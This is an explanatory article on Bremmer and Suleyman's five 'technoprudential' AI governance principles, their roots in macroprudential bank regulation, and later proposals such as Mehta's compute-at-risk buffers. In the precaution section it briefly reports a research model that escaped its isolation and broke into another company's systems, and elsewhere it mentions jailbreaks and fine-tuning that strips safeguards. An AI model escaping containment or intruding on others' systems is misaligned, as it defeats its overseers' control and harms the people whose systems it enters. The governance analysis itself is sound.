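# The five principles of "technoprudential" AI governance proposed by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman in 2023

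## From bank supervision to AI: the macroprudential idea and the August 2023 essay

Technoprudentialism is an approach to governing artificial intelligence that takes its model, and the "prudential" in its name, from bank regulation. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed it in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 16 August 2023. Bremmer was then president of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Suleyman was chief executive and co-founder of Inflection AI. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that AI governance should aim to find and reduce risks to global stability "without choking off AI innovation".

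The paradox of the title is that the features that make AI powerful also make it increasingly hard to govern. Bremmer and Suleyman write that the computation used for the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the European Union had needed ten years or more to produce its rules for older digital technologies. Trained models are also cheap to copy. Llama-1, a language model from Meta, leaked onto the internet in March 2023, within days of its release. All governments with the means to compete want the technology, so they are less willing to restrain it, and outside China a handful of private companies control it. As models improve, they become more valuable, spread further, and move more power away from the states that would have to write the rules.

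Bremmer and Suleyman derived five principles from this diagnosis (governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted) and proposed three new regimes. A scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would establish the facts. The United States and China would agree on measures like those used in arms control, with monitoring of advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board would prevent or respond to AI-related crises. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) justified the board by arguing that AI will almost certainly proliferate, which raises the risk that rogue actors turn it into a weapon.

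The board is the only proposed institution modeled on one in finance, but the mandate for the whole scheme also comes from finance. Whether the scheme would work therefore depends largely on whether anyone could do for AI what regulators do for the financial system.

### Macroprudential regulation

Traditional bank supervision is microprudential. A supervisor checks that an individual bank has enough capital to absorb likely losses, which protects the bank's depositors. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable, on the theory that a system can be fragile even when each bank in it looks sound.

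Piet Clement of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' bank in Basel, traced the word's history in *The term "macroprudential"* (2010). The earliest international use he found is in the minutes of a meeting of the Cooke Committee, a group of bank supervisors, on 28–29 June 1979. The members were discussing the rapid growth of international lending, above all to developing countries. Their chairman, W. P. Cooke of the Bank of England, spoke of the point at which micro-prudential problems "became what could be called macro-prudential ones". A Bank of England paper that October explained that the growth of each bank's lending can look sustainable even when the growth of total lending is not.

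For two decades the word "macroprudential" was used mostly inside central banks. In 2000 Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, defined it more precisely. Microprudential supervisors treat risk in the wider financial system as external to banks. Crockett argued that banks create much of that risk through their collective behaviour, so a step that is rational for each bank can ruin all of them.

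For example, suppose ten banks each hold assets of 100, made up of 60 in loans and 40 in the same bond. Each owes depositors 94 and has capital of 6. Banks must have capital of at least 5% of their assets, so all ten comply. Then each loses 2 on its loans, which leaves capital of 4 against assets of 98, or about 4.1%. The sensible remedy for a single bank is to sell 18 of bonds and repay depositors, which cuts its assets to 80 and brings its capital back to 5%. One bank can do this without moving the market, but if all ten try, they put 180 of bonds up for sale at once. If the price falls by 10%, each bank's 40 of bonds is worth only 36, and the loss of 4 wipes out its remaining capital, so all ten become insolvent by trying to meet the requirement.

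The crisis of 2007–08 turned the macroprudential idea from a specialist concern into policy. Clement found about 5,000 references to "macroprudential" on the internet for 2000 to 2007, and 123,000 for the next two years or so. In April 2009 the G20 countries replaced an older and smaller group, the Financial Stability Forum, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. According to the founding press release, BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), the board assesses weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates the authorities responsible for addressing them, and manages planning for cross-border crises at systemically important firms. Its members commit to applying international standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews.

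Much of the new toolkit came with Basel III, the international bank rules that supervisors drew up after the crisis. One tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks build up in good times and draw down in bad ones. According to BIS's *The capital buffers in Basel III* (2019), national authorities can set the buffer from 0 to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. They use the ratio of private credit to national income as a common guide. They announce increases up to twelve months ahead, but cuts take effect immediately. In the example above, if all assets are treated as equally risky, a full buffer would have given each bank 8.5 of capital. After losing 2, each would still have had 6.5 against assets of 98, well over the minimum, and no bank would have had to sell.

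Other requirements apply only to the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The FSB has published a list of these banks since 2011. The latest, dated 25 November 2026, names 29, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Each bank is placed in one of five groups by its score on thirteen indicators of size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. The capital surcharge is 1% in the lowest group, 1.5% in the second and 2% in the third. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth group, and the fifth is empty.

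Stress tests serve both kinds of supervision. Supervisors devise a severe recession scenario and calculate how it would affect each bank's capital. Because every bank faces the same scenario, the results can also show that many of them would fail for the same reason.

### What Bremmer and Suleyman took from finance

Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed the mandate of technoprudentialism from macroprudential policy, comparing it to the role of the FSB, the BIS and the International Monetary Fund, which try to contain threats to financial stability without sacrificing economic growth. They also borrowed the institutional form, a technocratic forum where officials pool their expertise, and the category of the systemically important firm. They argued that large technology companies matter to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks matter to financial stability, so a global body should have direct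 contact with them.

Their board would have a power that the FSB, on which it is modeled, lacks. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous AI model to the internet, the board would have the authority to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB's *Procedural Guidelines* (2021) state that its activities and decisions "shall not be binding" and create no legal rights or obligations.

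*Technoprudentialism* (2023), a companion briefing from Eurasia Group, also claims that macroprudential governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because all sides accept that financial stability is too important to everyone to put at risk. It says AI governance on the same model too would sit "above" geopolitics.

This is partly true. Washington and Beijing are rivals in most things, yet the FSB scores American and Chinese banks on the same scale, and five Chinese state-owned banks carry surcharges as a result. But politics was involved from the start. Clement reports that when central bank governors drafted a communiqué on international lending in 1980, they removed a reference to the "macro-prudential view" because some of them feared it would imply that supervisors had done their work badly. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 study for the London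 policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues note that poorer economies suffered from the 2008 crisis but had little influence over the rules that followed.

The same study points to a more basic difference. In 2008 all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, which gave them a common interest in repairing the financial system. Bremmer and Suleyman describe the United States and China as treating AI as a zero-sum contest, in which each government fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology. By their account, the two most important members of an AI forum in 2023 lacked the shared goal that can help such a body rise above politics.

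### Where the analogy strains

Financial regulators can measure what they supervise. An auditor can check the exposures on a bank's balance sheet, and a regulator can see that a capital ratio of 4.1% is below a 5% threshold. Supervisors can also track systemic importance from year to year. In the 2026 list of systemically important banks, BNP Paribas moved up a group and Japan's MUFG moved down one. Bremmer and Suleyman name no equivalent measure for AI. They call for audits and for regulators' access to important models, but they do not say what an auditor would measure or what level would oblige a company to act, so calling a company "systemically important" has no consequences for it.

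The FSB has no binding power, but it still matters because national supervisors with legal powers over their banks turn international standards into law. A Geotechnology Stability Board would need comparable authorities beneath it. Bremmer and Suleyman assume that national regulators would support the board, but when they wrote, most countries had not yet built that kind of AI supervision.

Governments founded the FSB and agreed on Basel III after a catastrophe, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman were asking them to act before one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that durable international regimes rarely come from foresight alone. Their examples include nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and banking after 2008. In both cases, experts had long understood the risk, but only a visible failure overcame political resistance. Wilkinson and colleagues judge binding coordination on AI close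 to impossible under present conditions, and say that better-designed summits or clearer principles will not change that.

This finding is awkward for anyone who proposes a set of principles, but Wilkinson and colleagues also found that crisis responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. The FSB grew out of a forum that was ten years old, and the macroprudential idea had been on record for almost thirty years. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing now for a crisis, with treaty texts that governments can adopt quickly, formal emergency mandates for state AI safety institutes, and technical means of shutting models down. On that view, a plan like Bremmer and Suleyman's should be finished before anyone is willing to adopt it.

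Even if the Geotechnology Stability Board were set up in time, it might act too late. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for international AI bodies in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and classed the board under "stabilization and emergency response". They found few published critiques of this type of body, so they suggested their own: once a dangerous system is in use, coordinating countermeasures through an international institution may be very difficult, or far too slow to stop one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

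The FSB's own routines support the worry. Its full membership meets in person at least twice a year, and conference calls normally require seven days' notice, although the chair can call extra meetings in an emergency. Finance can manage with this because central banks can lend to a stricken bank overnight. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to pre-empt crises as well as respond to them, which softens the objection. But the objection is strongest for their most concrete example, the removal of a dangerous model that someone has already uploaded, because anyone who downloaded the model before the order still has it.

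### An attempt at the missing numbers

In July 2026, Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley proposed what the essay had left out, AI counterparts to specific financial mechanisms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers one for each of six mechanisms associated with Basel III. The paper draws directly on the Basel Committee and the FSB and does not cite Bremmer or Suleyman, so it is better read as a second borrowing from finance than as a development of their essay.

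Mehta criticizes AI safety policy as almost entirely microprudential. Companies and evaluators test one model or one release at a time, and nobody watches for weaknesses that build up across the industry. A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on similar systems at several companies before any of them finishes its review. Companies also share cloud providers, training data and software tools, much as ten banks might hold the same bond. Mehta limits the scheme to systems that companies run internally for research and production, because the most capable versions often appear there first and are least covered by law.

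| Mechanism in finance | Mehta's counterpart for AI | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers scaled to risk | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier deployments | No full equivalent |
| Extra requirements for systemically important banks | A tier of "systemically important AI institutions" | The EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffers | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods | None |
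| Mandatory disclosure | Publication of computing use, safety results and incident counts | Partial, under the EU AI Act and in companies' own reports |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Partial, in early company safety policies |
| Technical expertise in central banks | A government unit with machine-learning specialists | State institutes in Britain and the United States, and the EU AI Office |

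The central measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do across the system if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. The measure works like a bank's risk-weighted assets, in that a higher figure means a larger buffer.

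Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, which a large laboratory uses as an internal research agent. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has broad access to tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes into a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15. The product is 3.15 × 10²⁵. Both factors are uncertain, however, and the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can access. Mehta gives autonomy a range of 0.55 to 0.85 and reach a range of 0.10 to 0.25, and takes the top of each:

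3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, and Model X falls into it only because the cautious estimate is used instead of the central one. The model also falls short on two other measures. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to break it, but only 588 count after discounts for evaluators who lack independence or full access, and the minimum is 1,000. It scores 0.62 for behaving consistently under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The laboratory must therefore cut the model's link to the pipeline until an independent audit, tighten its network isolation, stop adding users or tools, and commission outside testing.

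Mehta concludes that secrecy hurts a laboratory, since partial disclosure pushes the model into the top tier. But by the paper's own figures, even if the laboratory had disclosed everything about the model's tools and fixed its autonomy at 0.70, the upper estimate for reach would still have produced 5.25 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold for that tier. Uncertainty about how far the model's output travels has a larger effect, and a laboratory may not know how far that is.

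Because autonomy and reach are scaled relative to the current leaders, no score for A would change if every company's systems became twice as autonomous at once. Mehta wants to trigger the countercyclical controls partly by the growth of ECAR across the major laboratories, but that growth would not reflect such a shift. It would have to show up in two other inputs, dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard tasks for autonomous agents.

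The tier of systemically important AI institutions is where Mehta comes closest to Bremmer and Suleyman. It would cover laboratories whose failure would have serious consequences for the whole field because of their capabilities, share of computing power or place in other organisations' systems. Requirements would scale with a laboratory's overall footprint instead of with any single model. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the label mainly to give a global body direct contact with the largest companies, while Mehta attaches obligations to it, as the FSB's list does for banks. The American precedent for such labels has been unsteady. Mehta notes that the US council that designates systemically important financial firms tightened its framework in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change.

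Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banking. No accounting identity lets an auditor verify "AI capital", and no market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk as lenders reprice a bank's. Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles run for years. If the buffers fail, there is no lender of last resort. Companies would also have reason to game the measures, as banks gamed their risk weights until regulators set a floor under the banks' own calculations. Mehta also concedes the most damaging criticism, that ratios and tiers could make AI policy look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in finance, and so give false assurance.

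The reply is that the figures are provisional and trials should correct them. All the thresholds in the example are illustrative, and the scheme assumes that the major laboratories will comply. The next steps Mehta lists include a pilot at one laboratory, with standard tables meant to ensure that any two trained evaluators give the same model the same scores for autonomy and reach.

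## What each of the five principles requires

Bremmer and Suleyman gave each principle a paragraph or two in the essay, and shorter versions soon followed. Eurasia Group published the one-page *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) the same month. GZERO Media, Bremmer's news company, published a written summary and a video, also titled *The AI power paradox*, of Bremmer explaining the argument. In December 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman restated the principles in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article for F&D, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

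The versions differ in substance as well as length:

| Demand | Essay | One-page version | Written summary | Video | IMF article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove their systems safe | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Joining is easy and leaving is costly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rules cover the whole supply chain | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regulators keep a taxonomy of harms | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
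| Regulators get direct access to models | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the essay contains the two demands that would be hardest on an AI company, that it bear the burden of proof and that it give regulators access. The IMF article omits them, perhaps for lack of space, so a reader who knew only that article would think technoprudentialism milder than it is.

### Precautionary

The precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm justifies preventive action before anyone has proved the harm. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman describe it as "perhaps most vital" of the five. They argue that governments should prevent AI's worst harms rather than repair the damage afterward, because nobody knows how large those harms might be or whether they could be reversed.

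Bremmer and Suleyman argue that the risks and rewards are asymmetric, since too much constraint means forgoing AI's benefits and too little means risking catastrophe. Both are losses, so the asymmetry has to come from the fact that some disasters cannot be undone, whereas a society can still adopt a technology late. This argument is weaker than it looks because delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before a new drug arrives. It works best for harms that would damage a society's ability to correct itself. For example, Bremmer and Suleyman write that AI could weaken democracy in some countries, which would make it harder for them to regulate AI afterwards.

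Concretely, Bremmer and Suleyman want developers and owners to bear the burden of proving a system "safe above some reasonable threshold". Who bears this burden matters when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, tests might neither show that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon nor rule it out. The company must then wait if it has to prove safety, but can release the model if the regulator has to prove danger. Bremmer and Suleyman do not say what the threshold measures, how high it is, or who decides whether a developer has met it.

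The F&D article says only that policymakers should adapt the precautionary principle to AI and enshrine it in any regime. GZERO Media's version, "First, rules should do no harm", is a different principle because it urges caution about regulating AI rather than about releasing it. In the video on *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer calls AI "enormously dangerous", but also warns that creating powers to regulate it can be dangerous and can cut off innovation, and he asks those who govern to be humble. The essay's version stops the release in the inconclusive case above, but regulators following GZERO's version might hold back the rule instead.

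Other industries have a standard way of meeting a burden of proof like the one in the essay, called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four components: objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Bremmer and Suleyman did not set the objectives, so a developer has nothing definite to prove until someone does.

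OpenAI has begun to take on this burden voluntarily. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Chinese reporter Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

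OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, covers the later stages too. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The review examines the model and its safeguards. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

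Bremmer and Suleyman do not say in the essay at what stage the burden begins, so OpenAI's decision to apply it during training fills a gap in their proposal. But OpenAI also sets the standard, writes the case for having met it, and judges that case. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted binding regulation and said voluntary pledges, including one that Suleyman's company had signed, were no substitute.

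On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis, makes the narrower criticism that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a check is due, but perplexity does not measure whether the safeguards are good enough.

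### Agile and inclusive

Agile governance adapts and corrects course as AI changes. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that public institutions become rigid with age and that AI will change faster than they can. In the video on *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer gives the UN Security Council, NATO and the European Union as examples of institutions built to be hard to break, which also makes them hard to change. According to the F&D article, a rule passed today may be irrelevant in a few months, so policymakers should start from principles and avoid inflexible regimes.

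Bremmer and Suleyman say almost nothing about how to make governance agile. They write that it should mirror the technology more closely, without adopting Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things", but do not specify who may change a rule, on what evidence, how quickly, or who may object. Legislators could put expiry dates on their rules or let an agency adjust technical thresholds, but the essay includes neither option. The proposed scientific panel would report regularly on the state of AI, which would show regulators that a rule was out of date but give them no way to replace it. Bremmer and Suleyman propose no equivalent of the indicator and timetable used to change the countercyclical capital buffer in banking.

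Agility is also in tension with precaution. An agile regulator learns from mistakes, which works only if the mistakes are survivable. Precaution is meant for harms that might leave no chance to correct course. A regime could combine the two by starting strict and relaxing as evidence comes in, as drug trials move from small groups of patients to larger ones. The essay does not say which principle should come first.

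Inclusive governance involves everyone needed to regulate AI in practice, above all technology companies, because Bremmer and Suleyman think governments neither understand nor control AI. The companies would attend international summits and sign agreements on AI alongside governments. Scientists, trade unions and civil society would also have a role.

### Impermeable

An impermeable regime has no gaps through which a dangerous system could escape. Bremmer and Suleyman call for this because AI is easy to copy and because of the damage a single "breakout" model could do. They want rules in every country and at every stage of the supply chain, from chip production and data collection to training and end use. Joining should be easy enough to compel participation, and leaving should have consequences serious enough to deter anyone from breaking the rules. They do not say what those consequences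 would be, who would impose them, or what would happen to a country that never joined.

The essay contrasts AI with climate change, where success depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out this contrast for public goods in general, meaning benefits that everyone in a community shares. If member *i* contributes xᵢ, the amount X that the community enjoys can follow three rules:

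- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

Bremmer and Suleyman claim that AI safety follows a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines how well it protects an island. If three countries contribute 10, 10 and 1, they all get 1. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up instead, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The same three contributions would then total 21, and the laggard would reduce the total fairly little.

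Hirshleifer showed that communities come closer to the protection they need under the weakest-link rule than under summation. A member who does less than the others under the weakest-link rule lowers the protection for everyone, themselves included, whereas summation lets each member leave the work to others. This is encouraging for AI governance, but only where all the members want the protection. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to match the others' efforts, and a group that wants to use the model as a weapon has none. If one country refuses to contribute more than a certain amount, anything the others contribute above that amount is wasted, so they have reason to cut back too. This can lead to the regulatory race to the bottom that Bremmer and Suleyman fear.

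Total coverage requires each state to be much more reliable than the system as a whole. Suppose 195 states each have a 99% chance of preventing a leak in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them leaks that year is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. If each state is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to about 82%. To get 99% overall, each state would have to be about 99.995% reliable, which means failing about once in 19,000 years.

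Having fewer links helps more. If only five states could produce a dangerous model, 99% reliability in each would give a 95% chance of no leak. Controls on advanced chips can keep the number of producers low, but better algorithms steadily weaken these controls by reducing the number of chips needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 36,000 chips today would need 6,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years. The controls therefore delay new producers but don't stop them. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, so governments can do little to stop finished models from spreading.

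Open-weight models are a harder test because their developers choose to let anyone download the trained parameters, so no leak is needed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models that perform comparably to leading closed ones, and OpenAI published its first open-weight models since 2019. The report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. In late 2026 the French company Mistral released the open-weight model Large 4, and Amazon released another, Ergo.

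The report also states that nobody can recall weights after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that outsiders often modify and redistribute such models in many stages across several jurisdictions, and that generally nobody can monitor their use centrally. The supply chain described in the essay extends to the user, but a regulator cannot see what users do with a model on their own computers. None of these releases is necessarily the breakout model Bremmer and Suleyman have in mind. But if regulators effectively lose oversight once someone downloads a model, they have to judge each model before its release, which requires the threshold that the essay leaves undefined.

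### Targeted

Targeted governance matches each risk with its own tool and point of intervention. AI is a general-purpose technology, so its risks have little in common. Some are existing problems that AI makes worse, such as privacy violations, and others are new. Bremmer and Suleyman suggest that regulators might sometimes act where companies collect data, and sometimes where manufacturers sell advanced chips. Some uses would need only voluntary guidance, while others would need strict enforcement.

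Policymakers would maintain what the essay calls "a living and breathing taxonomy" of all of AI's possible effects and the best way to govern each, and use it to choose among the tools. The F&D article also calls for the taxonomy and adds that governance should be "risk-based, and modular". Neither version includes a draft of the taxonomy or says who would maintain it. A product's classification would determine how strictly the law treats it, so companies and governments would have reason to dispute the entries.

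The other demand is that regulators have an audit system that lets them examine the most important models directly, and staff with the skill to use it. Companies have since offered similar access on their own terms. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The essay's system would give access to public authorities, and the extent of that access would not depend on the company's consent.

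### A dangerous model posted online

The essay's hardest case, an extremely dangerous model that someone uploads to the internet, involves all five principles. Precaution applies first, before the upload. To prove an open-weight model safe, a developer would have to show that it stays safe whatever anyone does to it later. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update its safeguards or withdraw it, but can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Others can then remove the safeguards or build the model into an autonomous agent without the developer's knowledge. A strict burden of proof would therefore rule out most highly capable open-weight models, including many that would never have hurt anyone.

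Precaution conflicts with innovation over open-weight models. The same paper lists what open weights make possible, including private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits and less dependence on a few suppliers. Open weights also help safety research. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. Bremmer and Suleyman propose a middle way, with the United States and China working together to build safety limits into open-source software, for example on instructions for making pathogens. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

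Once the model is online, an impermeable regime needs every host in every country to remove it, because one surviving copy is enough to make more. An inclusive regime would already involve the hosting companies, which should speed up the removal. If the danger is that the model explains how to make a pathogen, a targeted regime might instead focus on the companies that sell the necessary biological materials.

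Targeting and total coverage also conflict over which models need rules. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the targeted approach, covering only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the current frontier, so as not to burden the rest. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous a year later, when better models exist and it no longer counts as frontier. Total coverage would still include that model, but it would also require tracking a growing number of mostly harmless ones.

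Agility conflicts with making it hard to leave the regime. Suppose a country joins when the regime forbids uploads of only a few extreme models, and two years later the regulators lower the threshold to cover models that the country's own companies publish. If the country can leave easily, it will, and its companies can keep publishing those models. But if leaving is hard, a cautious government will refuse to join or will demand a veto over every change, which would prevent the rules from changing quickly.

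Two statements in the essay bear on such conflicts, but neither settles them. Bremmer and Suleyman call precaution perhaps the most vital principle, which suggests that it should take priority, but "perhaps" leaves the ranking uncertain. Their overarching goal, to reduce risk without choking off innovation, restates the conflict over open weights and does not specify how much innovation a given reduction in risk is worth.

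Under the third, states should "always retain final veto power over policy decisions". This settles disputes between governments and companies, but not between governments. If each state has its own veto, a single government could refuse to remove the uploaded model from servers on its territory, leaving the gap that impermeability forbids. But the essay gives the Geotechnology Stability Board the power to have such a model removed, and it does not say whether the board or the objecting state would prevail.

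## How the five compare with other principle sets of 2023

Bremmer and Suleyman's five principles describe what AI governance should be like, whereas most of the AI principles that governments and companies issued in 2023 describe what AI systems should be like or what developers should do. Suppose a bank's AI model turns down loan applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from others. The model would violate a principle that AI systems should be fair, but none of the five principles forbids such discrimination, though the essay lists it among AI's harms. The five apply to the regulators, who should have had access to the model and a tool suited to the problem.

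Five official documents show the range of AI principles and commitments published in 2023. In March, the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (ways to challenge a harmful decision). In July, seven companies, including Suleyman's Inflection AI, made the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. On 30 October, the G7, a group of large rich democracies, issued eleven principles for developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. At a summit in England on 1–2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety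 Summit*. In December, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, with five principles for new international institutions.

| Set | Addressee | Legal force | Duty to show safety before release | Role of companies | Geographic reach | Rights or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technoprudentialism (August) | Policymakers | None; calls for binding rules | Yes, on developers and owners | Sign agreements alongside states | Every country | None |
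| UK white paper (March) | UK regulators | None at first | No; regulators may require tests | Consult with regulators and follow their guidance | United Kingdom | Fairness and redress |
| White House commitments (July) | Seven companies | Voluntary | No; companies test and report | Make the promises | The companies that signed | Research on bias and privacy |
| G7 principles (October) | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary | No; developers test before and during deployment | Carry out the principles | G7, with other countries invited to contribute | Human rights and non-discrimination |
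| Bletchley Declaration (November) | Governments | Political declaration | No; developers have a strong responsibility for safety | Do not sign | 28 countries and the EU | Human rights and fairness |
| UN interim report (December) | Designers of global institutions | Advisory | No | Take part alongside governments | Every country | Human rights law |

### Where the essay asks for more

Only Bremmer and Suleyman put the burden of proof on the developer. The White House text comes close, since it makes companies responsible for ensuring that products are safe before release, but none of its eight commitments requires proof of safety. Companies promised to test their models, share information about risks and publish reports on what they released. A company could keep all of these promises and still release a model whose tests were inconclusive, as long as it reported the uncertainty.

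The G7 went further in one respect by telling organisations not to develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". But the developer still judges whether a system poses such risks, whereas under the essay's principle someone else would first have to be satisfied that it does not.

The demand for a regime without gaps is also unusual. The White House commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 fell outside them. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights but could still choose to publish them. The G7 let each jurisdiction implement its principles in its own way, and the governments at Bletchley accepted that their approaches might differ. This flexibility probably helped these governments reach any agreement, but it also leaves room for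 the weak link that Bremmer and Suleyman fear.

The third distinctive demand is that companies sign international agreements together with states. Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. A separate statement from the summit's second day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten companies, including Inflection AI, alongside ten countries and the EU as backing testing of the next generation of models before and after release. China, which had joined the declaration, is not on this list. The essay calls for agreements that include both China and companies, and neither text does.

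### Common ground

The closest parallel to the five principles is a less prominent list in the British white paper. Besides its principles for AI systems, the UK government named six characteristics of the regulatory regime itself: pro-innovation, proportionate, trustworthy, adaptable, clear and collaborative. "Adaptable" corresponds to agile, "proportionate" to targeted, and "collaborative" to inclusive. None of the six corresponds to impermeable, and the list begins with "pro-innovation", whereas Bremmer and Suleyman's begins with precaution.

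Both documents argue that AI changes too fast for rigid rules, but they differ on legislation. The British government chose not to legislate at first and to let existing regulators apply the principles within their own sectors. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted binding national and international regulation, and wrote that the British approach "lacks the teeth to be effective". The need for adaptability can therefore support either delaying legislation or giving regulators wider powers.

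The white paper is more practical on two points. The government used "clear" to mean that businesses should know what the rules are, who enforces them and how to comply. The essay leaves those questions open. The government also admitted that its principles can conflict. For example, checking whether an algorithm is fair may require sensitive personal data about the people it assesses. Regulators would decide which principle should take priority in each case, while Bremmer and Suleyman don't assign that decision to anyone.

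Nearly all the sets include risk-based tools and broad participation. The G7 asked developers to act in proportion to the risks and called its list a living document, similar to the essay's proposed living taxonomy of harms. At Bletchley, governments endorsed proportionate regulation, suggested that countries might classify risks, and gave companies, civil society and academia a role in making AI safe.

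### Rights, fairness and redress

None of the five principles mentions human rights, fairness or redress. The omission partly follows from their model, macroprudential financial regulation. A macroprudential regulator tries to prevent a banking collapse and leaves complaints about unfair loan decisions to other authorities. Technoprudentialism could likewise concentrate on global stability while other laws protect individuals. But Bremmer and Suleyman offer their principles for "any governance framework", a much wider scope than global stability.

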